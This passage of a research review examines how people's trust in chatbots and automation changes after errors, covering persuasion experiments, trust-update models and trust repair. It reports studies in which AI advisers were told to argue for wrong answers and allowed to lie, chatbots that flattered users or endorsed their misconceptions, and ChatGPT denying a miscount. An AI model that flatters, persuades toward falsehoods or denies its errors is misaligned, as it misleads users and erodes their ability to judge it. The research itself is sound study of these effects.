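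People did not necessarily stop using ChatGPT, even when their trust in it fell sharply. Two respondents reported using language models less, and a few others had gone back to older sources for facts. One wrote that the experience "made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less." Many checked its answers instead. Overall, 38% said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, and another 51% said they did so selectively. Participants in the 2015 experiments did not have this option between accepting an answer and giving up on the system.

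Recalled reactions like these are weaker evidence than observed ones. Nobody had measured the respondents' trust before they met a hallucination, so they had to estimate from memory how much it had changed. Vivid errors are easier to remember, and people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. Some respondents said they verified everything, then mentioned accepting ChatGPT's summaries without question. People who had already quit were also less likely to take part, and the five non-users who did were asked only why they stayed away. Dhuliawala and colleagues used bets partly because what people report about their trust can differ from what they do. But losing a few cents to a simulated system is not much like finding a false figure in a report for one's boss.

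### When an error leads people to leave

Seeing the error is the best-supported condition for people abandoning a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by showing the model's results to some participants and not to others. When nobody points out an error, people often keep relying on the machine.

Whether people abandon a machine also depends on how attractive the alternative seems. In one of the experiments on business students, some participants were paid for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to meet a stricter standard. Those with the easier target were more confident in themselves (3.20 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.67), and fewer of them chose the model. The two groups were about equally confident in the model. People may therefore leave a machine because they think they can manage without it, even if their opinion of it hasn't changed.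 A chatbot user can count the letters in "seventeen" unaided but may have no other way to get a contract translated by the evening, so they may be more likely to keep using the chatbot for the translation.

The evidence that people abandon a model because they expected too much of it is weaker than it looks. Participants did expect far too much of the model, and Leffrang and colleagues based their hypothesis on the idea that people expect algorithms to be nearly perfect, but none of these experiments varied what people expected. In one airline experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked how the model had performed compared with expectations, from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). People who had watched it gave average ratings of 3.0 and 3.1, so they reported that it had done about as well as they expected. They may have adjusted their memory of what they had expected. Taken at face value,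 the ratings suggest that people can abandon a machine that has not violated their expectations.

An error probably damages trust more when the AI states it confidently. Participants in the betting game who saw only normal questions saw about 18 wrong answers, all given with fairly low confidence, and their bets still rose. But the group that saw confident errors also saw five failures in a row, so the effect of confidence can't be separated from the effect of a losing streak. A test of confidence alone would need two groups to see the same wrong answers in the same order, with only the stated confidence changed.

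The "seventeen" exchange combines a visible error, a confident tone and a task anyone can do without help. But it is only one error, and of the two experiments that isolated a single error, one found no special penalty for the algorithm and the other found a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A single error is therefore most likely to make someone stop using a chatbot for tasks they can easily do another way, and less likely to make them delete it.

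## Why do people often go on trusting a chatbot that is wrong?

In most experiments where people stopped trusting a machine, the researchers showed them its mistakes. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract, for example, doesn't later receive a corrected version. Without feedback, people may keep relying on a chatbot that has been wrong in every conversation so far.

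### Five conversations with an unreliable adviser

The best evidence for this comes from four experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a sealed jar of flies gets heavier when the flies land. The researchers chose questions that people tend to find difficult, each with two possible answers.

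Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. It established a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

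| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one the 123 participants had felt very unsure about. After the adviser had given four wrong answers in a row, 61% of them still let it change their mind, compared with the roughly 40% the researchers would expect by chance. Yet this group rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

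Continuing to trust the adviser may have been reasonable. On the benchmark, someone who starts with p = 0.9 and S = 10 should still believe, after four failures, that the adviser has a 64% chance of being right next time. By the researchers' interpretation of the confidence scale, participants thought their own answer had about a 60% chance of being right, so the adviser could still seem slightly more reliable than their own guess.

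When Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 people and no feedback, the adviser's record no longer affected how many people switched. About nine in ten did in every group.

Experiment 3 gave the adviser a harder task. The fifth question was now the one each of the 420 participants had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to it. With feedback, 67% followed an adviser that had been right on all four earlier questions, and 21% followed one that had been wrong on all four. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference could easily be chance, so four wrong answers had no detectable effect on the adviser's influence.

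The 67% figure counts against the idea that high expectations make an error more damaging. These people knew the right answer and had just seen the adviser answer four out of four questions correctly. Its first error should have shocked them, but two-thirds gave up the right answer for the adviser's wrong one. They had learned from feedback how reliable the adviser was, but this didn't help them spot its mistake.

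In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, before it had a track record, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the human 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. However, the human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and they had to defend an assigned answer that they had themselves rejected about half the time.

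These experiments probably overstate how easily a chatbot changes people's minds in daily life. Participants had little personal stake in flies or probability puzzles, earned nothing for correct answers and could not look anything up. The participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university. The older online sample in Experiment 4 always received feedback, so the results without feedback come entirely from students talking to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Five short conversations in one sitting also differ greatly from a year of daily use.

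### Why errors go unnoticed

A chatbot's error violates a user's expectations only if the user notices it. When a chatbot contradicts a user, the user has to work out which of them is wrong, and the more they trust the chatbot, the more likely they are to blame themselves.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The user thinks the chatbot is right with probability t and that they are right with probability q, and the two make mistakes independently. If they disagree, the probability that the chatbot is right is

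t(1 − q) / [t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q].

With t = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the probability that the chatbot is right is 0.86. The user concludes that the mistake was probably their own, and with S = 10 their trust in the chatbot should fall by less than half a point, compared with eight points for a confirmed error. If the user is 98% sure of their own answer, the probability that the chatbot is right drops to 0.16, and trust should fall by almost seven points even without feedback. Users therefore attribute a disagreement to the chatbot's error only when they are surer of their own answer than of the chatbot, so high trust keeps them from recognizing the errors that would reduce it.

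A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake gives them even less reason for suspicion. The first four conversations of Experiments 1 to 3 covered two correct answers and two mistakes, and the participant had been confident about all four. An adviser that was always wrong disputed the correct answers and endorsed the mistakes, while one that was always right did the opposite. Without feedback, participants could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments. Jones and colleagues deliberately balanced the design this way, but it makes the lack of any effect in Experiments 2 and 3 less surprising. A person who is usually right when they feel sure would have a better chance of catching a bad chatbot.

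In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix two faulty machine-learning models, one with help from a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and the other with help from a chatbot that corrected them. On average, the students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the one that agreed, which was not reliably better than no improvement. But 71% noticed no difference between the two, and the students rated them as equally reliable. One said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot." The sample was small, but each student could compare the two chatbots directly.

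Flattery may work in a similar way. Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in more than 3,500 conversations. Among the tactics in the AI adviser's first message, only flattery predicted success, with about two and a half times the odds of changing the participant's mind. The study did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

A friendly tone can also make false claims more believable. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to a Penn State news report (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers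 find*).

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. A chatty style makes people less likely to apply this assumption to the assistant, and so less wary of it. The result comes from comparing two styles, so it doesn't mean that most people believed the claim about ginger. It does show that people may not recognize even an absurd claim as a mistake, since this one is absurd only to someone who knows a little about cancer.

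*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found a similar effect with a chatbot that used emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" The chatbot gave 199 people wrong answers to three of six factual questions. The warm style roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer, but it did not reliably lower how many questions they got right. Fluent writing may also hide errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising a chatbot's errors as its answers became more fluent and plausible.

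People often go on trusting a wrong chatbot partly because it can explain its answers. A confident explanation, unlike a bare answer, gives them a reason to doubt themselves. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues gave some participants only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer. In the fifth round, 17% of those participants accepted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

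Feeling knowledgeable about a subject seems to give people little protection against a chatbot's errors. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to mislead about those subjects, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to mislead. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who felt familiar with a topic agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers. People who knew more about chatbots in general were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

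People also miss a chatbot's errors when the effects are delayed or hard to trace. The harm from bad advice about a pension or a diet may take years to show, and by then many other things could have caused it. Someone whose job application is rejected can't tell from the rejection whether the chatbot's cover letter was to blame. Some questions, such as how to handle a quarrel with a friend, may never get a clear answer.

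### What brings errors to light

Firm, correct prior knowledge helps people resist a chatbot's false claims, but only partly. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that an AI adviser arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were right and 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Confidence alone is also a poor guide to whether someone is right, because participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence. The questions were deliberately tricky, so people's confidence is probably better founded on everyday matters.

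Some errors are hard to defend without contradiction. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The jar is half full on day 9, but many people say day 5. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations. Across all the questions, the AI advisers rarely backed down, but when they did after disagreeing with a participant, their success rate fell from 71% to 8%. The chatbot in Husk's video never backed down, but it contradicted itself so plainly that listeners could notice without an outside source.

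To notice most errors, people have to check another source. Liao and Sundar tested three ways of encouraging this: a small warning icon, a button that participants could click to check the answer, and a button they had to click before continuing. A fourth version had none of these. According to McVerry, the warning icon was not enough, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button to check. When clicking was optional, nearly half of participants did it. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was. The compulsory button avoids that problem, but few commercial chatbots would make users click through a check after every answer.

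People also don't reserve their checking for the answers that need it. Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages their participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a source other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked its answer. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, so they were again less likely to find evidence that would lower their trust. Opening more ordinary web pages didn't predict better answers either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results are often misleading.

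People who doubt a chatbot's answer may still trust the chatbot. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 88% of the time if it was right and only 54% if it was wrong. But by the fifth conversation, participants whose adviser was always wrong relied on it as much as anyone else. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 77 people used a language model with planted misinformation to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied on it too much sometimes hesitated over false information before accepting it.

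People can notice that something is wrong without losing trust in the chatbot that said it, and they often need feedback before they do. They don't need feedback when a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, because they can be certain it is wrong. Jones and colleagues used counting the r's in "strawberry" as an attention check, since almost anyone who is paying attention will get it right.

How much trust a chatbot loses depends on how noticeable its errors are, which can have little to do with how common or harmful they are. Suppose that in 200 answers a chatbot miscounts letters twice and gives false information about medicines 20 times. Its user notices both miscounts but only one of the medical errors. The chatbot was right 89% of the time, but the user noticed only three errors and so estimates its accuracy at 98.5%. If the developer fixes only the counting, the chatbot's real accuracy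 rises to 90% and its apparent accuracy to 99.5%. If the developer fixes only the medical errors, both figures rise to 99%. The user then trusts the chatbot slightly less than if only the counting had been fixed, even though it is much safer.

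## Is the loss of trust a sudden step or a gradual decline?

After a user notices a chatbot's mistake, their trust in it might fall slightly or collapse. Most experiments on machine errors can't show which happens, because researchers usually report averages over many people.

Suppose that 100 users each believe a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and then see it make a mistake. Their average belief falls to 82% if all of them lower their belief to 82%, but also if ten of them lower it to 10% and the other 90 don't change their minds. Because 82% is the benchmark update for people with S = 10, the group would look rational in the second case even though none of its members had reacted in proportion to the evidence.

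Averages also make sudden changes look gradual. If ten people each quit a chatbot overnight, one per week, average use falls steadily by ten percentage points a week, although nobody's own use declined gradually.

### A gradual change in belief can end use abruptly

People can suddenly stop using a chatbot even when their belief in its accuracy changes smoothly. Suppose someone answers 85% of a certain kind of question correctly on their own, and uses the chatbot whenever they think it would do better. While they believe it is right 90% of the time, they use it for every question of that kind. If one mistake lowers that belief to 82%, they stop using it. Someone who would get only 60% right alone would keep using it after the same drop.

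Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, analysed an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. They could switch between automatic and manual control at any time during each four-minute trial, but most people used only one for the whole trial. When the automation developed a fault that grew from trial to trial, more and more people switched to manual control, so the group's reliance declined gradually even though most individuals switched completely.

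Gao and Lee then simulated 100 operators with sharp switching points. The chance that an operator was using the automation followed an S-shaped curve,

100% / (1 + e^(−5.13·(x + 0.09))),

where x is trust in the automation minus confidence in working by hand. If both run from 0 to 1, a drop in x from 0.5 to −0.5 cuts the chance from 95% to 11%. The small drop in the example above, from 0.05 to −0.03, cuts it only from 67% to 58%. The curve is smooth because random fluctuations in trust make the operators switch at different moments. A smooth curve for a group is therefore no evidence against sudden switches by individuals.

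### Why people may be slower to return than to leave

In Gao and Lee's model, an operator has a belief B about how capable the automation is. While the operator can see how it performs, the belief moves towards its true capability C:

new B = old B + (C − old B) / k.

A large k represents a display that conveys little. When the operator can't see how the automation performs, the belief drifts back towards its starting value instead. Trust T follows belief with a delay:

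new T = (1 − s)·old T + s·new B + random noise.

Trust changes more slowly when s is smaller. Self-confidence, the operator's confidence in working by hand, follows the same kind of equation. The operator abandons the automation when trust falls more than a margin θ below self-confidence, and returns to it only when trust is more than θ above self-confidence.

Suppose θ is 0.05 for the user who is right 85% of the time. They stop using the chatbot when their trust drops below 0.80 and return when it rises above 0.90. At a trust of 0.85, whether they are using the chatbot depends on whether they had already stopped. Engineers call this dependence on history hysteresis. If trust follows the benchmark with S = 10, one failure lowers this user's trust to 0.82, and they keep using the chatbot. A second lowers it to 0.75, and they stop. They would then have to see 19 right answers in a row before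 they returned.

Someone who has stopped using a system may never see that it has improved. Gao and Lee point out that an air traffic controller can watch how well a radar works without acting on it, whereas an office worker learns how well a photocopier sorts pages only by using it. In their simulation, operators abandoned both kinds of system equally fast when a fault developed. After the fault had gone, they were slower to return to a system that they could judge only by using it. A chatbot is like the photocopier, so a former user won't notice an improvement unless, say, a colleague shows them a good answer.

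Research on robots provides some evidence that people delay returning to an automated system after it becomes more reliable. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, describe an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which operators could let a robot navigate by itself or steer it with the robot's assistance. Once reliability had improved, operators waited longer to return to the autonomous mode than they had waited to leave it. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, also report that drops in reliability affected how often and when people switched modes, but that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance.

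A slow return doesn't prove that users have separate points for leaving and returning. For example, with S = 10 and even a single switching point at 0.85, a user leaves after one failure and returns only after three successes.

*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that history matters. The researchers showed 42 students videos of a self-driving car. Some participants saw the car succeed in all of the first ten videos, and others saw it fail in all ten. In the next 20, the car succeeded 95%, 80% or 70% of the time. Participants' trust ratings soon matched the car's new performance, whatever they had seen first, but the first ten videos still affected whether they chose to take control. People with similar trust can therefore behave differently because of what they saw earlier,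 at least when they are answering questions about a video rather than driving.

### How far trust falls from one moment to the next

Researchers have to measure trust before and after each event to find out whether trust itself can drop in one step. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, criticised the usual practice of asking about trust only after a session with a robot, which hides changes during the session and can let the first and last events distort people's answers. Their experiment examined trust in real time. A summary of a robot-trust project on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that failures had a "direct and immediate influence" on trust, which describes how soon trust fell but not how far.

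In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured the size of each change in trust. They showed 75 people 150 pictures, then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

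| The aid's recommendation | The participant's answers | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right both times | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong both times | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong, then right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right both times | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong both times | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right, then wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered trust in the aid by about four points, which is far from a collapse. Trust fell more when people gave up a right answer to follow the recommendation than when they ignored it, so they partly judged the aid by the outcome. Failures lowered trust about three times as much as successes raised it, which Yang and colleagues cite as further evidence that trust is easier to lose than to build. But the benchmark predicts a larger ratio, four to one, for someone who thinks the aid is right 80% of the time. Trust ratings aren't probabilities, so this comparison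 is rough, but it gives no sign of overreaction.

Trust could still have collapsed in a few cases despite these small averages. For each row of the table, the researchers combined a person's reactions to all trials of that kind, then averaged across people. They also excluded values more than three standard deviations from the mean. This is a common way to remove errors, but it would also remove anyone whose trust had collapsed. Judging by the published spread, the rule would exclude average falls of more than about 17 to 19 points.

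Older results are similarly ambiguous. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 50 trials, and a pump failed in two of them. Yang and colleagues describe a large fall in trust after each fault, but Gao and Lee cite the same experiment as evidence that faults lower trust over time rather than instantly. Both could be right if trust dropped sharply and then kept falling for a while.

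### Two models of changing trust

One model extends the benchmark by letting failures count for more than successes. Yang and colleagues describe a version by Guo and Yang (2020), in which trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard way of representing uncertainty about a probability. After c successes and f failures, average trust is

(a + v·c) / (a + b + v·c + w·f),

where a and b represent the person's starting opinion, v is the weight of a success and w the weight of a failure. With both weights set to 1, this is the benchmark formula. Suppose that a = 9, b = 1 and v = 1, but that w = 5. One failure then lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.60, and it takes 45 successes to restore it.

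In the model, trust also becomes more stable with experience. If the same person has first seen 300 successes, one failure lowers their trust by less than 0.02. The failure would have to count as much as about 300 successes to cut their trust to 0.50. Giving failures more weight than successes can therefore explain a steep fall in a new user's trust, but not a collapse after a year of good answers.

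Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, use a switched linear model, which applies one equation when a system performs well and another when it performs badly. Both have the form

new T = A·old T + B·P + G·e,

where P is the system's performance and e represents the environment. The coefficients A, B and G change when P crosses a cut-off. Further adjustments keep trust within its scale. For example, a bad period might multiply trust by 0.7, while a good one multiplies it by 0.95 and adds five points. Trust of 90 out of 100 would then fall to 63 in one bad period and take 26 good ones to recover.

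In this model, performance just below the cut-off can affect trust very differently from performance just above it. However, Williams and colleagues built the cut-off into the equations, so a good fit wouldn't prove that people have one. They also sample trust only when it has changed by more than a set amount. This spares people constant questions, but it makes even a smooth decline appear in the data as a series of steps.

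To fit the model, the researchers had 51 people supervise simulated robots searching for survivors. They estimated coefficients for each person, for groups who reacted similarly, and for everyone together. They suggest that the group coefficients may be the most practical, since it could be easier to tell which group a new user belongs to than to estimate all of that user's coefficients.

### Most reported beliefs don't move

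The experiment by Biswas and colleagues provides the most detailed data on individual beliefs. About two-thirds of participants' estimates did not change after feedback, so the average response understates how strongly people reacted when they did change their estimates.

The researchers expressed the response as a slope, where 1 means estimates move as far as the benchmark and 0 means they don't move.

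| Estimates included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All | 0.49 |
| All except sequences best described as never changing | 0.68 |
| Sequences with at least two changes | 0.72 |
| Only estimates that changed | 0.95 |

The last figure leaves out every estimate that stayed the same, which is bound to make the response look stronger. It therefore doesn't prove that people follow Bayes' rule whenever they react.

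Biswas and colleagues then used a two-part, or hurdle, analysis to model first whether an estimate changed and then, if it did, in which direction and by how much. Larger surprises made a change more likely. For someone who believes the assistant is right 90% of the time, a failure is a surprise of 0.9 and a success a surprise of 0.1. The researchers estimate that this person's odds of revising that belief are almost three times as high after a failure as after a success. Among the 2,352 estimates that changed, those that changed after a failure ended up about 19 points lower than those that changed after a success, given the same starting point.

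These results could mean that people ignore feedback until it surprises them enough, then react to it fully. Someone who responds this way might overlook a series of ordinary mistakes and then suddenly lose trust after a bizarre one. Biswas and colleagues call the pattern a "belief update gate", but they stress that they have not found a mental mechanism that works like a switch.

The way people use a slider could produce the same pattern. Suppose a participant's belief falls smoothly from 90% to 86% to 82%, but they round their answers to the nearest ten. They will report 90, 90 and 80, which looks like no reaction followed by a sudden one. Tired participants may also leave the slider alone because a small change doesn't seem worth reporting.

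Each task had only ten trials, which is too few to identify how a particular person updates their estimates. The researchers compared models on 656 sequences, each covering one person's estimates in one task. A model in which the estimate never changes fitted best in 35.5% of them. A model with different learning rates for good and bad news came next, with 26.1%. The threshold model, in which an estimate changes only when it differs from the benchmark by at least a certain amount, fitted best in 5.0%, and the plain benchmark in 0.9%.

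The researchers tested the comparison on simulated people whose true model was known. It correctly identified 48% of those with a threshold, 60% of those who never changed, and 40% of those who learned differently from good and bad news. For the other four models, it was right at most 16% of the time. The 5.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people have a threshold.

In a comparison that included more models, one with a "changepoint" was the best model for 15.4% of sequences. The changepoint is a change in how strongly someone reacts to evidence, not a sudden drop in their belief, so this result doesn't show a collapse in trust.

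Participants differed widely, and the differences were fairly consistent across tasks. When the never-changing model fitted a participant best on two tasks, it also fitted best on the third 82% of the time, compared with 11% when it fitted best on neither of the other two. Knowledge of AI, enjoyment of thinking and general trust in automation did not explain which participants the model fitted. Participants who never changed an estimate in all 30 trials had not seen less surprising results than the others. At the end of each task, their estimates were still off by about 30 points on average, while everyone else's error had fallen from about 31 points to 21.

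When an estimate did change, it moved by about 12 points on average. The published results don't show how often someone's trust collapsed after a single failure. The data are public, though, so researchers could count how many estimates fell by, say, 50 points or more.

### Claims that trust collapses at a threshold

*Trust Repair Strategies in Conversational Search* (Omodara, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Strathclyde, makes the most explicit claim that trust in a chatbot collapses at a threshold. In its "Dual-Threshold Model", users have one limit for failures of competence, such as wrong facts, and another for emotional failures, such as a lack of empathy. Trust breaks down when a user reaches either limit, or when the combined damage approaches an overall limit. Omodara concludes that trust has "identifiable collapse points", beyond which it is much harder to repair.

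The thesis's data don't support this conclusion. In the relevant experiment, 52 people used a banking chatbot that made deliberate errors and then, after an attempt at repair, worked properly. In a questionnaire at the end, they rated how much they had trusted it after the error. On a five-point scale, average trust fell from 4.5 to 2.5 for factual errors but only from 4.5 to 4.1 for slow replies. As mistakes accumulated, trust declined and then levelled off at around 3. Omodara interprets this plateau as a sign of a threshold, but at a plateau trust has stopped falling rather than collapsed. Omodara also acknowledges elsewhere in the thesis that there were "no special thresholds of error".

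A fall from 4.5 to 2.5 is large, but ratings given afterwards can't show whether it happened in one step. The experiment also didn't estimate separate limits for competence and emotion. Nobody seems to have directly tested, in published work, whether trust in a chatbot falls in a single step. The threshold model in the comparison by Biswas and colleagues comes closest.

### Telling a step from a steep slope

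A direct test would vary the severity of an error in small increments and record each person's belief immediately before and after the error. The table shows two hypothetical sets of results with the same averages.

| Error | If trust declines smoothly | If trust collapses | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Everyone loses 5 points | 1 person in 16 loses 80 points | 5 points |
| Moderate | Everyone loses 10 points | 1 person in 8 loses 80 points | 10 points |
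| Severe | Everyone loses 20 points | 1 person in 4 loses 80 points | 20 points |

If trust declines gradually, each person loses more of it after a worse error. If it drops in a sudden step, a worse error increases the number of people who lose trust, but each of them loses the same amount.

Two separate clusters of results would not prove a step, because the benchmark alone would produce them if some people had weak priors and others strong ones, even if nobody had a threshold. Researchers would therefore have to test the same people with errors of different severity. A person with a weak prior should react in proportion to each error, while a person with a threshold should ignore the milder errors and react strongly to the more severe ones. The sequences would need to be much longer than ten trials, with the errors in varied order and enough good answers between them for trust to recover.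 Paying people for accurate estimates would give them a reason to report small changes.

Sudden stops in use need a different test, in which researchers vary the accuracy of the alternative. If people leave when the chatbot no longer seems better than the alternative, a more accurate alternative should make them leave at a higher level of trust. To study delayed returns, researchers could show people who have stopped using the chatbot the answers it would have given them. If they return as soon as their trust regains the level at which they left, a lack of information explains the delay. If they still stay away, they probably have separate trust thresholds for leaving and returning.

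No finite dataset can distinguish a true step from a very steep slope, but experiments can show how narrow the transition is. If making an error slightly worse turns a 2-point loss of trust into a 50-point one, it hardly matters in practice whether the decline is continuous.

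## Does trust return after a slip?

Trust may recover even after a steep fall. The user may then see good answers, or the chatbot may apologise, explain itself or otherwise change how the user sees the mistake. A run of good answers is more direct and stronger evidence of reliability than an apology, because a chatbot can apologise without having improved.

### Recovery through good performance

On the benchmark, a user who starts at 0.9 needs nine right answers to make up for one wrong one, so even someone who bears no grudge should regain trust slowly. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked such a recovery in 38 people who played a 20-minute firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused to help for 30 seconds. The players couldn't see that it was getting somebody out of the building. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and told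 the others that it had to help someone evacuate first. It then worked normally until the end. The table shows average trust on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It had to help someone evacuate | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Later good performance restored about half of the lost trust among people who got no explanation. It restored nearly all of it among those who got one, although their trust had at first fallen almost as far. A full recovery was reasonable in that group because the explanation implied that the robot had not failed.

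Explaining may help less than these ratings suggest. On a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game, trust fell by about six points in both groups. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some players may have been reacting to its tone.

Good performance doesn't always bring trust back so quickly. In the betting game, for example, bets stayed low through 45 normal questions.

### What a repair is meant to change

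Esterwood and Robert (2022), who study trust in robots, list four common forms of trust repair: apologies, explanations, denials and promises. A system can also show that it has corrected the fault. Each of these repairs is meant to change a different belief the user holds.

| Repair | Belief it is meant to change | When more trust is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Whether the system accepts fault and will do better | The same mistake has become less likely |
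| Explanation | Why the failure happened, and so whether it will recur | The explanation is true and the cause is rare or avoidable |
| Denial | Whether the system was at fault | It was not at fault |
| Promise | How the system will perform next time | It can keep the promise |
| Demonstrated correction | What the system can do now | The correction also works on new cases |

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) says researchers believe that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations by informing people, but it describes the results for robots as mixed. Forgiving a chatbot gives a user no reason to change their estimate of how often it is right, but an explanation can change how much a failure should count. Suppose a user with p = 0.9 and S = 10 accepts that an unclear question partly caused a wrong answer, and counts the answer as half a failure. Their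 belief falls to 9 / 10.5, or 0.86, instead of 0.82, and five right answers restore it instead of nine.

Denials and promises can reduce trust further. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had tried a simpler way to repair trust, and denying a failure was sometimes worse than saying nothing. In Husk's video, ChatGPT in effect denied its mistake to someone who could count the letters himself.

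### Failures of competence and failures of honesty

How well an apology works depends on what the user thinks went wrong. The user may see a competence violation, which is a failure of skill such as miscounting letters, or an integrity violation, which is a breach of honesty or principle. Fuoli and colleagues explain that in research on trust between people, an integrity violation typically means that someone deliberately abused another person's trust for personal gain.

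Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, compared apologies with denials as ways to repair trust. Apologies worked better after a failure of competence, and denials worked better after an alleged failure of integrity, according to a summary from Washington University in St. Louis. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, explain the difference by what each response fails to do. An apology does nothing to dispel guilt, a denial gives no sign that the person will do better, and saying nothing has both drawbacks.

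Guilt probably matters more in cases of dishonesty because competent people often make mistakes, whereas honest people seldom cheat. One admitted deception is therefore much stronger evidence of dishonesty than one admitted mistake is of incompetence. This doesn't justify a chatbot denying that it misled people, since a false denial is another deception and helps only until the user finds out.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) compared an error with a deliberate decision that caused the same harm. In a computer game, 44 students followed a virtual guide on two military missions. The guide, which was a robot for half of them and a human soldier for the rest, was supposed to steer them around explosives. On each mission, a bomb went off a few metres ahead. The guide later explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the bomb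 or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Students rated its ability, its benevolence (whether it had their interests at heart) and its integrity from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
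| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

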